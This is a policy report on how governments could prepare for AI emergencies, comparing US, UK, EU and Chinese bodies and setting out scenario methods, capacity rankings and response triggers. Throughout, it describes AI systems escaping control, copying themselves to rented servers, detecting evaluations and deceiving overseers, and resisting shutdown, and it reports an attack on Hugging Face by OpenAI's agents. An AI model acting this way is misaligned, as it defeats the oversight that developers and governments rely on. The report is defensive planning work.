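El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* pointed out that, when Trump announced the task force, nothing the government had released gave it a role in enforcing the accord. By December the task force at least had a supervisory role. Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date.

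This is faster progress than sceptics of voluntary agreements might have expected, though the signatories promised only to aim at goals, which is an easy promise to keep. The milestones are mostly about prevention. For example, one planned control is meant to stop models from reaching digital systems in unexpected ways, which should make an escape less likely. None of the reported milestones requires a company to say what it would do in the first hour after an escape, or whom it would call. The six signatories also don't include Amazon or Microsoft, which run very large cloud businesses where an escaped copy of a model might rent servers.

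The administration defends this approach by arguing that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Kupor told Curi that a regulatory scheme built on today's knowledge could have unintended consequences, and he and other officials believe that audits and reports to boards carry serious consequences under securities law. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective but needs government collaboration. Kupor's point about fast-changing technology is a good one, but it also supports having a planning unit, because a government that expects its rules to date quickly should want people working out the next response before the current one fails.

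#### Strengths and limits

The task force has better reach than any earlier American body. Its members run or advise the Pentagon, the Treasury, the intelligence agencies and the FTC, and it reports to the president. Clayton has access to intelligence that a standards agency would rarely see, such as evidence that a foreign state had stolen a model's weights. But intelligence officials may struggle to share such evidence with the cloud provider that needs it, because the provider's engineers on duty probably lack security clearance.

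Its members disagree about how much oversight AI needs. Curi describes Bessent and Wiles as having encouraged some oversight behind the scenes, while Michael and Sacks are wary of regulation that could slow development or reduce competition. Michael now designs the reporting system and Sacks leads the risk study. Both may do their jobs well, and developers may be more open with officials who are not looking for reasons to regulate them. But if the reporting system has no penalties and the study recommends no new powers, the government would have to rely on developers' goodwill in its first real emergency.

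The group's short term is probably its most serious limit. A group that lasts 120 days can write a report, but it can't keep a duty desk running or update its plans when the next model appears. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. The president could extend the term or turn one of the committees into a permanent office. Kupor has suggested that the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. In that case, someone would need to decide before mid-February who receives the notifications that Michael's committee has told companies to send.

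### The EU, China and Australia

The European Union started with legal power over AI developers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can demand documents, conduct its own model evaluations, require developers to restrict or withdraw models, and impose fines. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents.

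These powers suit a company that has released an unsafe product. They fit a runaway copy less well, because the copy is no longer on sale and the cloud provider hosting it may not have helped develop it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also gives a developer up to five days to report a breach in which a model's weights leave its systems, which is reasonable for a careful first account but far too slow for containment. Police and national security powers remain with the member states, so the AI Office would need a prior agreement with 27 governments, or at least with the few that host most of Europe's large data centres.

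China's national emergency plan, issued in February 2025, puts AI under the same general emergency system as earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics. The system follows a formula known as "One Plan, Three Systems". The plan states what should happen, and the three systems are the responsible institutions, the mechanisms through which they work together, and the laws that authorise them. Officials manage an emergency in four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery.

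This design is appealing because planners for a new hazard can use existing institutions, working procedures and legal authority. A Chinese planner can start from a hierarchy that runs from the State Council, China's cabinet, down to county governments, while a British planner has to find someone to take responsibility for AI emergencies. Chinese officials can also put more pressure on companies than most of their Western counterparts can.

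However, the hierarchy is organized by location. Local governments handle emergencies in their own areas, and higher levels take over when an emergency spreads or grows. A flood moves down a river slowly enough for each level to call the next, but a model could spread to servers in four provinces within minutes, leaving no county with a good claim to be in charge. A general plan also gives responders little guidance on handling a runaway model. Including AI in the plan settles who has authority in principle, but somebody with technical skill still has to write the detailed plan.

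Australia has been debating a similar step, which would give AI its own place in the national crisis management framework. The framework names a lead minister and a coordinating agency for different kinds of hazard. Opponents argue that most AI emergencies would resemble a hazard already listed, such as a cyberattack or disease outbreak, and that responders should not have to argue about the cause before they begin. Supporters argue that somebody has to prepare for emergencies the list doesn't cover. It might make sense to keep the existing leads for response and name a separate lead for AI planning.

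### How the homes compare

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, based on each body's mandate rather than its performance in a real AI emergency.

| Body | Access to secrets | Legal power | Technical skill | Reach across departments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Early, if developers agree | Very little | High | Low |
| UK Cabinet Office | Good on intelligence, poor on models | Through ministers | Low | High |
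| US CAISI | Early, if developers agree | Very little | High | Low |
| Pentagon steering committee | Good on intelligence | Over the armed forces | Medium | Within the Pentagon |
| White House task force | Good on intelligence | Through its members' agencies | Borrowed | High, until February 2027 |
| EU AI Office | By legal demand | High over developers | Medium | Low in an emergency |
| China's emergency system | By official demand | High | Unclear | High |

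Technical skill and reach across government are rarely found in the same office. The British and American testing institutes both sit in science or commerce departments, far from the officials who run emergencies. Skill is much easier to move than reach, since an institute can lend three engineers to the centre of government for a year but can't be given the prime minister's authority. This favours putting the planners near the centre and bringing the engineers to them.

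### An emergency preparedness unit

The most detailed American proposal for a dedicated body, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), predates the task force by two years. In it, Wasil, Smith and colleagues examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to three threats: loss of control, theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each threat, they wrote a plausible scenario, listed how officials might detect it and respond, and looked for gaps.

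In the loss-of-control scenario, a company's previous model made AI research two to three times faster, and its new one makes it about ten times faster. Tests suggest that the new model can tell when it is being evaluated and will soon be able to deceive its overseers. The safety team fears that the model could hack its way out and copy itself to a remote data centre. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. National security officials have heard of such risks but rank them below China and AI-enabled weapons.

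The story is useful because the failure comes well before the escape. The evidence exists inside the company, and the people who have it can't reach anybody who would act on it. Several of the recommendations address this directly:

- **A preparedness unit** would forecast capabilities that matter for security, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency.
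- **A hotline** would have staff who can recognise an AI emergency when a caller describes one.
- **Regular interviews** with developers' employees would bring up concerns that nobody thought worth a call.
- **Resident inspectors**, modelled on those at nuclear plants, would work inside the companies with privileged access to security information.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a fair test of these ideas. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI says it only identified its agents as the likely culprits on 20 July. A hotline for worried employees would have done little in that first week, since employees apparently didn't know that OpenAI's agents were responsible. A hotline that also took calls from victims could have helped a great deal. If Hugging Face had described an unusually large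 and well-coordinated attack to an AI specialist on 13 July, the specialist could have asked every major developer to check its logs that evening.

An inspector at OpenAI might also have helped, but only with permission to read the logs and a reason to look. Nuclear inspectors check plants against detailed rules that have changed slowly over decades, whereas AI inspectors would have no comparable rulebook and would need to follow research that changes every few months. The small number of companies makes the idea more practical, since two inspectors at each of the accord's six signatories would be only twelve people. A government might still struggle to recruit twelve who were good enough.

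The accord's auditors are a partial substitute because they will also look inside the companies, but each company hires its own. Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to send the auditors, so that an inspector who found something alarming would report it to Washington rather than to the company. For contingency planning, whom the auditor reports to matters more than how often the auditor visits.

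The unit is the hardest part of the proposal to judge. Wasil and colleagues point to the White House's pandemic preparedness office, which Congress and the president gave similar planning, coordination and briefing duties. This precedent shows that the American government can create such an office, but not that the office will have enough staff or survive a change of president. The hotline is the better place to start because it costs little, and even a government that doubts loss-of-control scenarios would want to hear early about a stolen model.

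### A technical agency in the lead

CNAS preferred CAISI to lead, supported by an interagency working group that would report regularly to Congress. It reasoned that technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies, so the government should build on the one civilian body that can talk to them as an equal.

CNAS judged that voluntary information sharing would probably become inadequate as developers had more to lose from transparency. It wanted the White House science office and CAISI to prepare a plan for mandatory information sharing and testing in case that happened. This is a good example of a pre-arranged response in policy, because Congress would not have to pass the law now, but officials would have a draft ready if a developer stopped cooperating.

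As the lead agency, CAISI would have two conflicting roles. Its testers depend on developers voluntarily showing them unreleased models, but it would also have to say when those developers had become too secretive and the law should compel disclosure. Companies might then show it less. A small office in the Commerce Department would also struggle to give instructions to the Pentagon or the FBI, however good its engineers were. The working group would help, but in a fast emergency the National Security Council would probably take over, even if CAISI were still formally the lead.

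The White House has so far chosen differently, leaving model reviews in Commerce and giving the coordinating role to the Director of National Intelligence. That choice extended the coordinator's reach but weakened its link with the testers. CAISI could still provide the permanent staff after the task force's term ends. To do so, it would need more money, as CNAS recommended, and a senior White House official who responded to its requests.

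### A division inside a national AGI project

A more radical idea from 2025 assumes that a government brings frontier AI development into a single project with its own planning division. The planners would work beside the researchers, see each model during training and report to people who could stop it. They would not need voluntary agreements with competing companies, because there would be only one developer to watch.

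This design clearly gives the planning division the best access to secrets, and the division would probably have strong legal power too. But it recreates, on a much larger scale, the problem of a planner inside a company. The project's leaders would want to finish before a rival country did, and the planning division would report to them. Secrecy could also cut the division off from cloud providers, hospitals and local police, who would have to deal with the consequences of an escape. And if the emergency began with a mistake by the project's leaders, no outside body would know enough to notice.

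The design also depends on a government deciding to take over AI development, which may never happen. It is still worth keeping as a contingency plan, because a government that did so in a crisis would have little time to decide where to put its planners. That government would also need a second unit outside the project, with its own access to the test results, as a safeguard.

### One lead body or a network

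The case for a single lead body is strongest in the first hours of an emergency. A cloud provider that finds a runaway copy of an AI system needs one number to call, and the person who answers needs to know which official can sign an order. Wasil and colleagues wanted clearer responsibilities because an AI emergency can cross department boundaries faster than departments can negotiate. A single lead also makes it clear who must answer for an outdated plan.

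A network of agencies makes better use of existing expertise than a single new AI office would. Health officials understand outbreaks, cyber agencies understand intrusions and financial regulators understand bank runs, and each has contacts that a new office would take years to build. Several bodies are also harder to silence than one. If the lead decided a warning was politically inconvenient, a testing institute with its own line to ministers could still raise it. A network also doesn't disappear when a president closes one office.

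Much of this disagreement goes away if planning and response have different leads. The right leader for a response depends on the emergency. Different agencies should lead the response to a model that attacks banks and to one that helps someone make a pathogen, even if the same company developed both. One office can handle planning for all of these emergencies. It can keep the scenarios, compare departments' plans and notice when two plans rely on the same six engineers. It can also run the duty desk, which passes each emergency to the right agency within minutes.

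The unit would probably work best at the centre of government, in the Cabinet Office in Britain and in the National Security Council or a permanent successor to the task force in the United States. It would need only a small staff, including engineers on loan from the testing institute, along with the right to see results for unreleased models and the authority to make each department write its part of the plan. The testing institute should stay separate so that developers keep talking to it and it can contradict the planners.

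A president or prime minister could arrange most of this by instruction, but legal power over cloud providers and developers usually requires legislation. Legislatures are slow in calm years and tend to be careless in a crisis, so the unit should start drafting the law in its first month, even if it expects to wait years for it to pass.

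## Writing scenarios and working out what they demand

A new planning unit can't prepare for every possible future, so it has to choose a few and work out what they would require. It decides how far ahead to look and which uncertainties matter most, writes the scenarios, then lists and ranks the response capacities they require. The early choices need the most care because they shape the scenarios, and the unit won't list a capacity that no scenario requires.

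### Choosing a horizon

Experts' forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive vary too much to set a planning horizon. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some leaders of AI developers expect AGI within four years. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text and then checked it, recommend using forecasts to decide which scenarios to write, rather than planning around a single date.

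A unit can instead start from the preparation that takes it longest. If a new law takes three years, a unit that looks only two years ahead will always discover the need for it a year too late. The unit then has to compare this preparation time with a rough estimate of how long it has.

### A lead-time calculation

One common measure of AI progress is task length, the time a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates it mainly from software tasks. If task length keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time left before it reaches some target is

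t = D × log2(target ÷ present)

where D is the doubling time and the logarithm counts the doublings still to come.

Suppose the unit is worried about a model that can do 40 hours of skilled work with 80% reliability. Such a model might be able to find money, rent servers and keep a copy of itself running, although nobody has shown that 40 hours is the right threshold. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put the present level at 3.1 hours. Forty hours is about 13 times that, or 3.7 doublings away.

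How long this takes depends on which trend the unit uses. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months at 80% reliability. METR's 2025 trend had a doubling time of 207 days, and its January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days. Both METR figures are for 50% reliability, so using them here assumes that the doubling time is the same at 50% and 80%.

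| Doubling time | Time from 3.1 to 40 hours | Date reached, counting from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | May 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 months | September 2027 |
| 207 days | 25 months | July 2028 |

Mistakes about the present level matter less than mistakes about the doubling time. If the 3.1 hours were 20% too high, the middle estimate would move by less than six weeks. But the doubling time depends on where the trend starts. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes METR figures of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, both at 50% reliability, which imply a doubling every three months. METR's January 2026 table gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Starting the trend at GPT-4 raises the doubling time to about four and a half months.

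The choice of success rate has an even larger effect. Doubling every four months from 12 hours in February 2026 gives 40 hours around September 2026, a year before the middle estimate in the table. A 50% success rate may well be the better standard for a runaway copy, because a model that can try the same escape many times needs to succeed only once.

The unit also has to redo the estimate regularly. If the four-month trend held, task length at 80% reliability would be almost nine hours by December 2026, and only nine of the original 15 months would be left. The trend could also slow down or speed up. The measure may fail just when the unit needs it, since METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The Government Office for Science points out that the tasks are also tidier and easier to check than most real work.

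#### Comparing it with the time to prepare

Laws vary in how quickly they take effect. California enacted its frontier AI law, SB-53, in September 2025, and it applied from January 2026. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, to apply from January 2027. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 and set August 2026 as the start date for its rules on reporting serious incidents, almost 26 months later. A law on the EU's schedule would take effect after the 40-hour model on all three estimates, even if politicians had agreed on the text in June 2026. They would usually need a year or more to agree on one.

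Hiring times vary so much that a unit should estimate them from its own records. If it needs six months to win a budget, four to recruit, three to get security clearances and two to train people (all invented figures), the team will be ready after 15 months. That is just in time on the middle estimate if the unit started in June and no key candidate turned the job down.

This comparison shows why the two-year limit in Britain's National Security Risk Assessment suits AI poorly. On the slowest trend, the limit would have excluded the 40-hour model in June 2026 by a month. On the faster trends, it would have included the model, but a law on the EU's schedule would already have been too late.

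### Choosing the axes

An axis is an uncertainty that planners vary from one scenario to the next, such as whether AI progress slows or continues. Each axis with two possible values doubles the number of combinations, so planners soon have too many to use and must discard most of them.

The Government Office for Science developed its first set of scenarios in 2023, drawing on more than 70 experts. It combined possible outcomes along five axes, which gave 32 combinations. The office then checked every outcome against every other and threw out combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

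The six axes in the 2026 set are capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Job losses used to be part of adoption, but reviewers persuaded the office to separate them. A hospital could use AI everywhere and keep all its staff, or use it in one department and dismiss everybody there. A good test of whether two axes should be separate is whether one could change while the other stayed the same.

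The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began its scenarios with a list of 25 factors. It set aside those that mostly act through other factors, such as a global recession, and those that mostly follow from them, such as job losses. That left nine yes-or-no questions, including whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer leads its competitors by at least a year. The answers can combine in 512 ways. CFG's staff discarded the combinations that were implausible, inconsistent or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with comments from 20 experts who had no direct ties to the AI industry.

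Discarding scenarios deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because it often depends on predictions. CFG, for example, ruled out a US–China arms race without automated AI research, which removes a quarter of the 512 combinations. It reasoned that AI would probably not become a high enough national security priority without the rapid gains that automation would bring. But governments can race to develop a technology years before it works, because they expect it to work. CFG was open about its reasons and didn't assign likelihoods to the scenarios it kept, but by dropping others as implausible, it in effect gave them a likelihood close to zero.

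### Contrasting worlds

The UK's five worlds show how contrasting scenarios can help a planner. The last column of this table applies each world to the case of a runaway copy of a model. All of that column's entries are inferences except the one for Open Frontier.

| World | AI in 2030 | A runaway copy in this world |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress has slowed, and organisations give AI limited autonomy | Defenders can probably treat it as an ordinary cyber incident |
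| Open Frontier | Progress has slowed, but many developers have similar models and anyone can download powerful ones | Rogue systems have already coordinated many copies and evaded shutdown |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, people still check it, and allies share safety standards | An escape is less likely, and allied governments can compare notes quickly |
| Transformation Economy | Two American developers dominate, and AI has replaced many office workers | Shutting down a model could also shut down services that Britain relies on |
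| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and some systems conceal their goals | Responders may not be able to trust their own AI tools |

The most useful comparison is between the first two worlds, which both have the lowest capability score on the office's scale. Yet in the second, Open Frontier, rogue systems gather resources and resist shutdown. A finance ministry that wanted to cut the planning unit's budget because AI progress had slowed would have to explain why it expected the first world rather than the second.

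The Government Office for Science left likelihoods and British policy out of the scenarios so that departments could test their own policies in each world. The scenarios are broad enough for every department to use, so a planning unit has to add a lot of detail before it can derive anything from them. For instance, the Open Frontier scenario includes rogue systems, but a planner has to decide whose servers they run on and who notices them first.

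CFG's *The future of AI* has five main scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each has two endings. In Plateau, the leading developer makes a last, enormous attempt at a better model in 2027. If it fails, AI becomes a cheap and useful tool that people have time to get used to. If it succeeds, a competitor publishes a similar model, hackers remove its safeguards by December, and small firms and local governments suffer waves of ransomware attacks. Because both endings start the same way, planners can look for the first event that would distinguish them and ask whether there would still be time to act.

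In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, took about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives through a simpler set of scenarios. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the three axes along which they vary: how quickly capabilities grow, how well people can control AI, and how many developers are at the frontier. The scenarios are AI Stall, Precarious Precipice, Hypercompetition, Hyperpower and Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence, or AI far beyond human abilities). Superintelligence is controllable in both Hypercompetition and Hyperpower, but Hypercompetition has two or more such systems and could lead to war, while Hyperpower has only one and could lead to global tyranny.

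Each of the Canadian scenarios usefully comes with a possible response, but for the last three that response is some kind of international cooperation. A planning unit would need to turn that into something much smaller, such as an agreement with two allied governments on who calls whom about a stolen model. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe their work as a starting point, so it may be reasonable for them to leave this step to planning units.

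The four scenarios in the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* also deal with whether AI progress speeds up or slows down. A unit with limited time would probably learn more by adding local detail to one of these scenario sets than by writing a new one.

### One detailed story

AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, instead follows a fictional American developer through a rapid sequence of events as its AI systems take over more and more of AI research. A story like this puts events in order, which the broader worlds mostly don't, so planners can stop at any month and ask what a minister would know, whom the developer would have told, and which decisions could no longer be delayed.

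A vivid story can start to feel like a forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo later moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. They think the change matters little operationally, because expectations are still much earlier than they were five years ago. But it could be quite important for a planning unit, since three extra years might let a government pass a law that it otherwise could not. A plan written around the story should work with either date, so the unit can give events relative times, such as "four months after the model begins to automate research", instead of calendar dates.

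### Thousands of computed cases

Planners who don't want to rely on a few hand-picked futures can use a computer to test thousands. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, described methods for finding near-term actions that hold up across a wide range of futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, explain one of these methods, robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan, model it under many different assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common.

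RAND's main example is a water agency in Southern California. In 2005 the agency adopted a 25-year plan that relied heavily on groundwater and recycled water, without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, and in 120 of them the total cost was at least 20% higher than the agency's best estimate. Three conditions had to occur together to produce these high costs: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less rain soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

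The agency then considered checking its supplies every five years and taking corrective action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. This alone cut the number of bad cases to about 30. Extra investment in recycling and in storing water from wet years brought it down to 25. Most of the improvement came from the regular checks and corrective action, which is encouraging for planners who can't afford to build everything now.

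A second example shows how the method can find a hidden assumption. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, and two government bodies had estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 factors and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would later pay uninsured victims. The two bodies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, but at almost any other level of payment the insurance saved taxpayers money.

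AI scenarios are hard to model because nobody has a credible equation for how a society responds to a rogue superintelligence. But a unit can model a small part of a crisis. To use invented rates, if the number of runaway copies of an AI doubled every six hours, a single copy would become 16 after a day and 4,096 after three days. If the number doubled once a day, there would be eight after three days. By varying the doubling time and the hours a cloud provider takes to act, planners could see when having staff on duty at weekends would keep a nuisance from becoming a disaster, without knowing how fast a real copy would spread.

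### How selection fails

Earlier planners' failures came mostly from what they left out. Britain's influenza planners, for example, could have been better prepared for COVID-19 without predicting a coronavirus. If one of their axes had been whether people without symptoms could infect others, half of their scenarios would have included this kind of spread, which caused so much trouble.

The United States had a more lopsided list. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of its 15 National Planning Scenarios from the mid-2000s concerned terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security derived its Target Capabilities List from these scenarios, so the imbalance carried over into what the government prepared to do, and the scenarios kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed. If each scenario counted equally, a capability that helped only against terrorism could score 80%, while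 one that helped only in the other three scenarios could score at most 20%.

Entry rules, such as the time and likelihood limits in Britain's assessment, can exclude a hazard before anyone has considered it. Mengesha and colleagues take these limits from accounts published in 2018 and 2021, so the government may have changed them since. They also report that the national risk register treats AI as a chronic problem that gradually makes other risks worse, rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency. The government's documents can therefore cover AI without giving planners an AI emergency to plan for.

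Scenarios can also be out of date by the time they appear. The Government Office for Science created its first AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A unit might do better to release a rough set of scenarios within weeks and correct it every few months. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any scenarios with long timelines if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research.

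### From scenarios to response capacities

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a small pilot that works from scenarios through to a ranked list. It applies capability-based planning, a defence method in which "capability" means what this report calls response capacity. The pilot covers four classes of threat and varies three things within each.

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
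|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many have access to the AI | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or hasn't improved itself |
| Concentration of power | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised actor | AI acts alone or a person approves |
| AI and biology | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised actor | Few or many have access to the AI |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or unintended | Few or many have access to the AI | AI acts alone or a person approves |

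Three axes with two values each give eight slots per class, or 32 altogether. The team filled the slots with scenarios from published work, keeping the most severe when several fitted. It reports 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, so a few slots were presumably empty. Filling slots makes it hard to end up with 12 versions of the same attack, and anyone who disagrees with the selection can see which axis to change.

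The team then listed 65 response capacities. Each combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment", which would mean cutting off a model that is already in use. Raters judge each capacity in each scenario, beginning with three yes-or-no questions that the team calls gates:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for it? If not, the raters leave the other boxes blank.
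- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it because nothing else could realistically take its place?

A capacity that gets a "no" on the second gate stays on the list, but the government has to build it beforehand, so a planning unit should often look at these entries first.

Each measure then gets two ratings from 1 to 3. The first is for effectiveness, which runs from negligible to a major change in the course of the crisis. The second is for externalities, meaning the harm that the measure itself does, which runs from lost money and staff time to damage that lasts for years or falls on people who were hardly at risk. It makes sense to rate these separately because shutting down every large data centre in a country, for example, might be very effective and also do terrible harm. Each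 scenario also gets a severity rating of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to human survival.

The ratings depend heavily on timing. Raters divide a scenario into moments and score an action at the first moment when it is needed, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action could reach its target. In the runaway copy scenario, the need to cut off the servers arises when the weights leave the developer's network, but the government might find out only three days later, when a cloud provider calls. The raters score how well the cut-off would work at that point, when there may be many more copies to find.

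They also judge each capacity as if any needed earlier in the chain were missing and any needed later were in place. For example, they would judge the cut-off as if nobody could trace the copies but somebody could repair the damage afterwards. This keeps one strong capacity from making the others look better than they are.

### Ranking under different rules

There is no single score at the end. Instead, the government chooses a rule, and each capacity's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets that rule. The pilot uses five:

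- **No-regret:** the capacity applies, is at least partly effective, and does no severe harm.
- **Decisive-only:** it changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm.
- **Do-no-harm:** it is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort.
- **Load-bearing:** it is at least partly effective and has no substitute.
- **Worst-case:** it is load-bearing in a scenario that threatens human survival.

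A small example with invented ratings shows how this works. E is effectiveness, X is externalities, N marks a necessary capacity, D marks one that a government could improvise, and a dash means not applicable.

| Response capacity | Runaway copy (severity 2) | Engineered pathogen (severity 2) | Attack on banks (severity 1) | Self-improving rogue AI (severity 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring agencies and firms together | E2 X1 N | E2 X1 N D | E2 X1 D | E2 X1 N |
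| Cut off data centres | E3 X2 N | – | E2 X3 | E3 X3 N |
| Trace copies of a model | E2 X1 N | – | E1 X1 D | E2 X2 N |

Counting the scenarios that meet each rule gives these scores:

| Response capacity | No-regret | Decisive-only | Do-no-harm | Load-bearing | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring agencies and firms together | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Cut off data centres | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
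| Trace copies of a model | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Bringing people together comes first under three of the rules but never decides the outcome by itself. Cutting off data centres scores poorly under the no-regret rule, mainly because the raters thought it would do severe harm in two scenarios. If they lowered X from 3 to 2 for the rogue AI, its no-regret score would double and equal that of tracing. Replacing the pathogen scenario with a second runaway copy would also double the score for cutting off data centres, without anybody changing a rating.

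### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 response capacities, each at most twice, and say they consider the ranking tentative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries still came near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions met the standard in just 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model came first with 32%.

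If this result held up with more raters, a government could begin with coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. But the method partly produces this result. Almost any crisis goes better when the right people are talking to one another, so raters can easily count coordination as partly effective in every scenario. Containment helps in fewer scenarios, but a government that coordinated well and had no power to shut anything down would still fail to stop a runaway copy of an AI system.

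The most worrying result is that some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 rated capacities, with no realistic substitute for any of the 12. If each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. At 99% each, all 12 would work 89% of the time. The 90% and 99% figures are invented. The odds in a real crisis are probably better, because people find workarounds that raters didn't think of. But nobody has rated another 52 capacities, and some of those may be necessary too.

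Governments would also struggle to improvise. For all but one of the 13, the ratings indicated a need for preparation. The gap between what the scenarios demanded and what a competent government could put together at the time was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. The difference makes sense because states already have health agencies and cyber defenders, but few have experience taking control of a data centre from an AI system.

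Some smaller findings help check the scenarios themselves. Scenarios within one threat class differed about as much as scenarios from different classes, which suggests that a unit should spend more time on its axes than on its list of threats. One scenario, about winning a race to AGI, had no indispensable capacity. Either the list of capacities was incomplete, or emergency response can't solve that problem. Every scenario fitted at least two of the British government's five worlds, although Slow Burn ruled out most of them.

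### How far to trust the ranking

The main obstacle to a better version is people's time. A full matrix of 65 capacities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 cells. At an assumed ten minutes per cell, which may be optimistic, one rater would need about 300 hours, or eight working weeks. A government could spare that much time, but each cell needs several raters, including both people who have run emergencies and people who understand AI. Mengesha and colleagues also tried language models as raters, but they warn that the models need to be checked against experts first. Even then, a government might hesitate to let an AI system judge which measures against AI systems are necessary.

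Even with ten expert raters, a rating of something no government has ever done, such as hunting for copies of a model across several countries, would be an informed guess, and all ten might share the same wrong guess. The team also preferred threats with a clear starting event or tangible harm, which are easier to rate. This leaves out slower crises, such as the mass unemployment in Transformation Economy, so a labour ministry would find very little it could use on the pilot's list.

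The method also describes what a crisis would demand, but each government has to find out for itself what it already has. A British unit could start with the National Capabilities Assessment.

Finally, the ranking doesn't account for how long each capacity takes to build, so a unit has to add this itself. Suppose it has 15 months, as in the middle estimate above, and needs one month to name a lead agency and 18 months to develop tools for tracing copies (both durations are invented). Naming the agency may well rank higher, and the unit should do it this month. But the tracing tools would be three months late even if work began today, so the engineers should start on them without waiting for the agency to be named.

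## Setting triggers and agreeing responses in advance

Tools for tracing a runaway copy of a model are of little use if nobody knows when to use them. A planning unit therefore has to write instructions for using each response capacity that are clear enough for a tired duty officer to follow at the weekend.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets out most of an instruction linking a trigger to an agreed response. It describes a system that monitors models during training and testing, and pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

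The best feature of this rule is that anyone who wants to continue has to prove continuing is safe, so a team that can't agree about the evidence still has to stop. But OpenAI's description leaves out which of the three teams makes the decision when they disagree, and what would allow the work to resume.

### A complete example

A usable response has six parts: a trigger, the evidence required, a decider, a measure, a deadline and a condition for standing down. This is how a developer might fill them in for the runaway copy (all the details are invented).

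| Part | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A network log shows a file as large as a frontier model's weights leaving for an address that isn't on the approved list |
| Evidence required | A second log confirms the transfer, or nobody can explain it within 20 minutes |
| Decider | The security duty officer, or the deputy if the officer doesn't answer within five minutes; neither needs an executive's approval |
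| Measure | Cut the cluster's outside connections, stop the model, save the logs, ask the cloud provider at the receiving address to freeze the account, and notify the government's duty desk |
| Deadline | Cut connections within 30 minutes of the alert, call the provider within 45 and notify the government within 60 |
| Standing down | The head of security and someone outside the model's team both sign that the transfer was harmless, or that responders have found and deleted every copy; until then, they review the measures every 24 hours |

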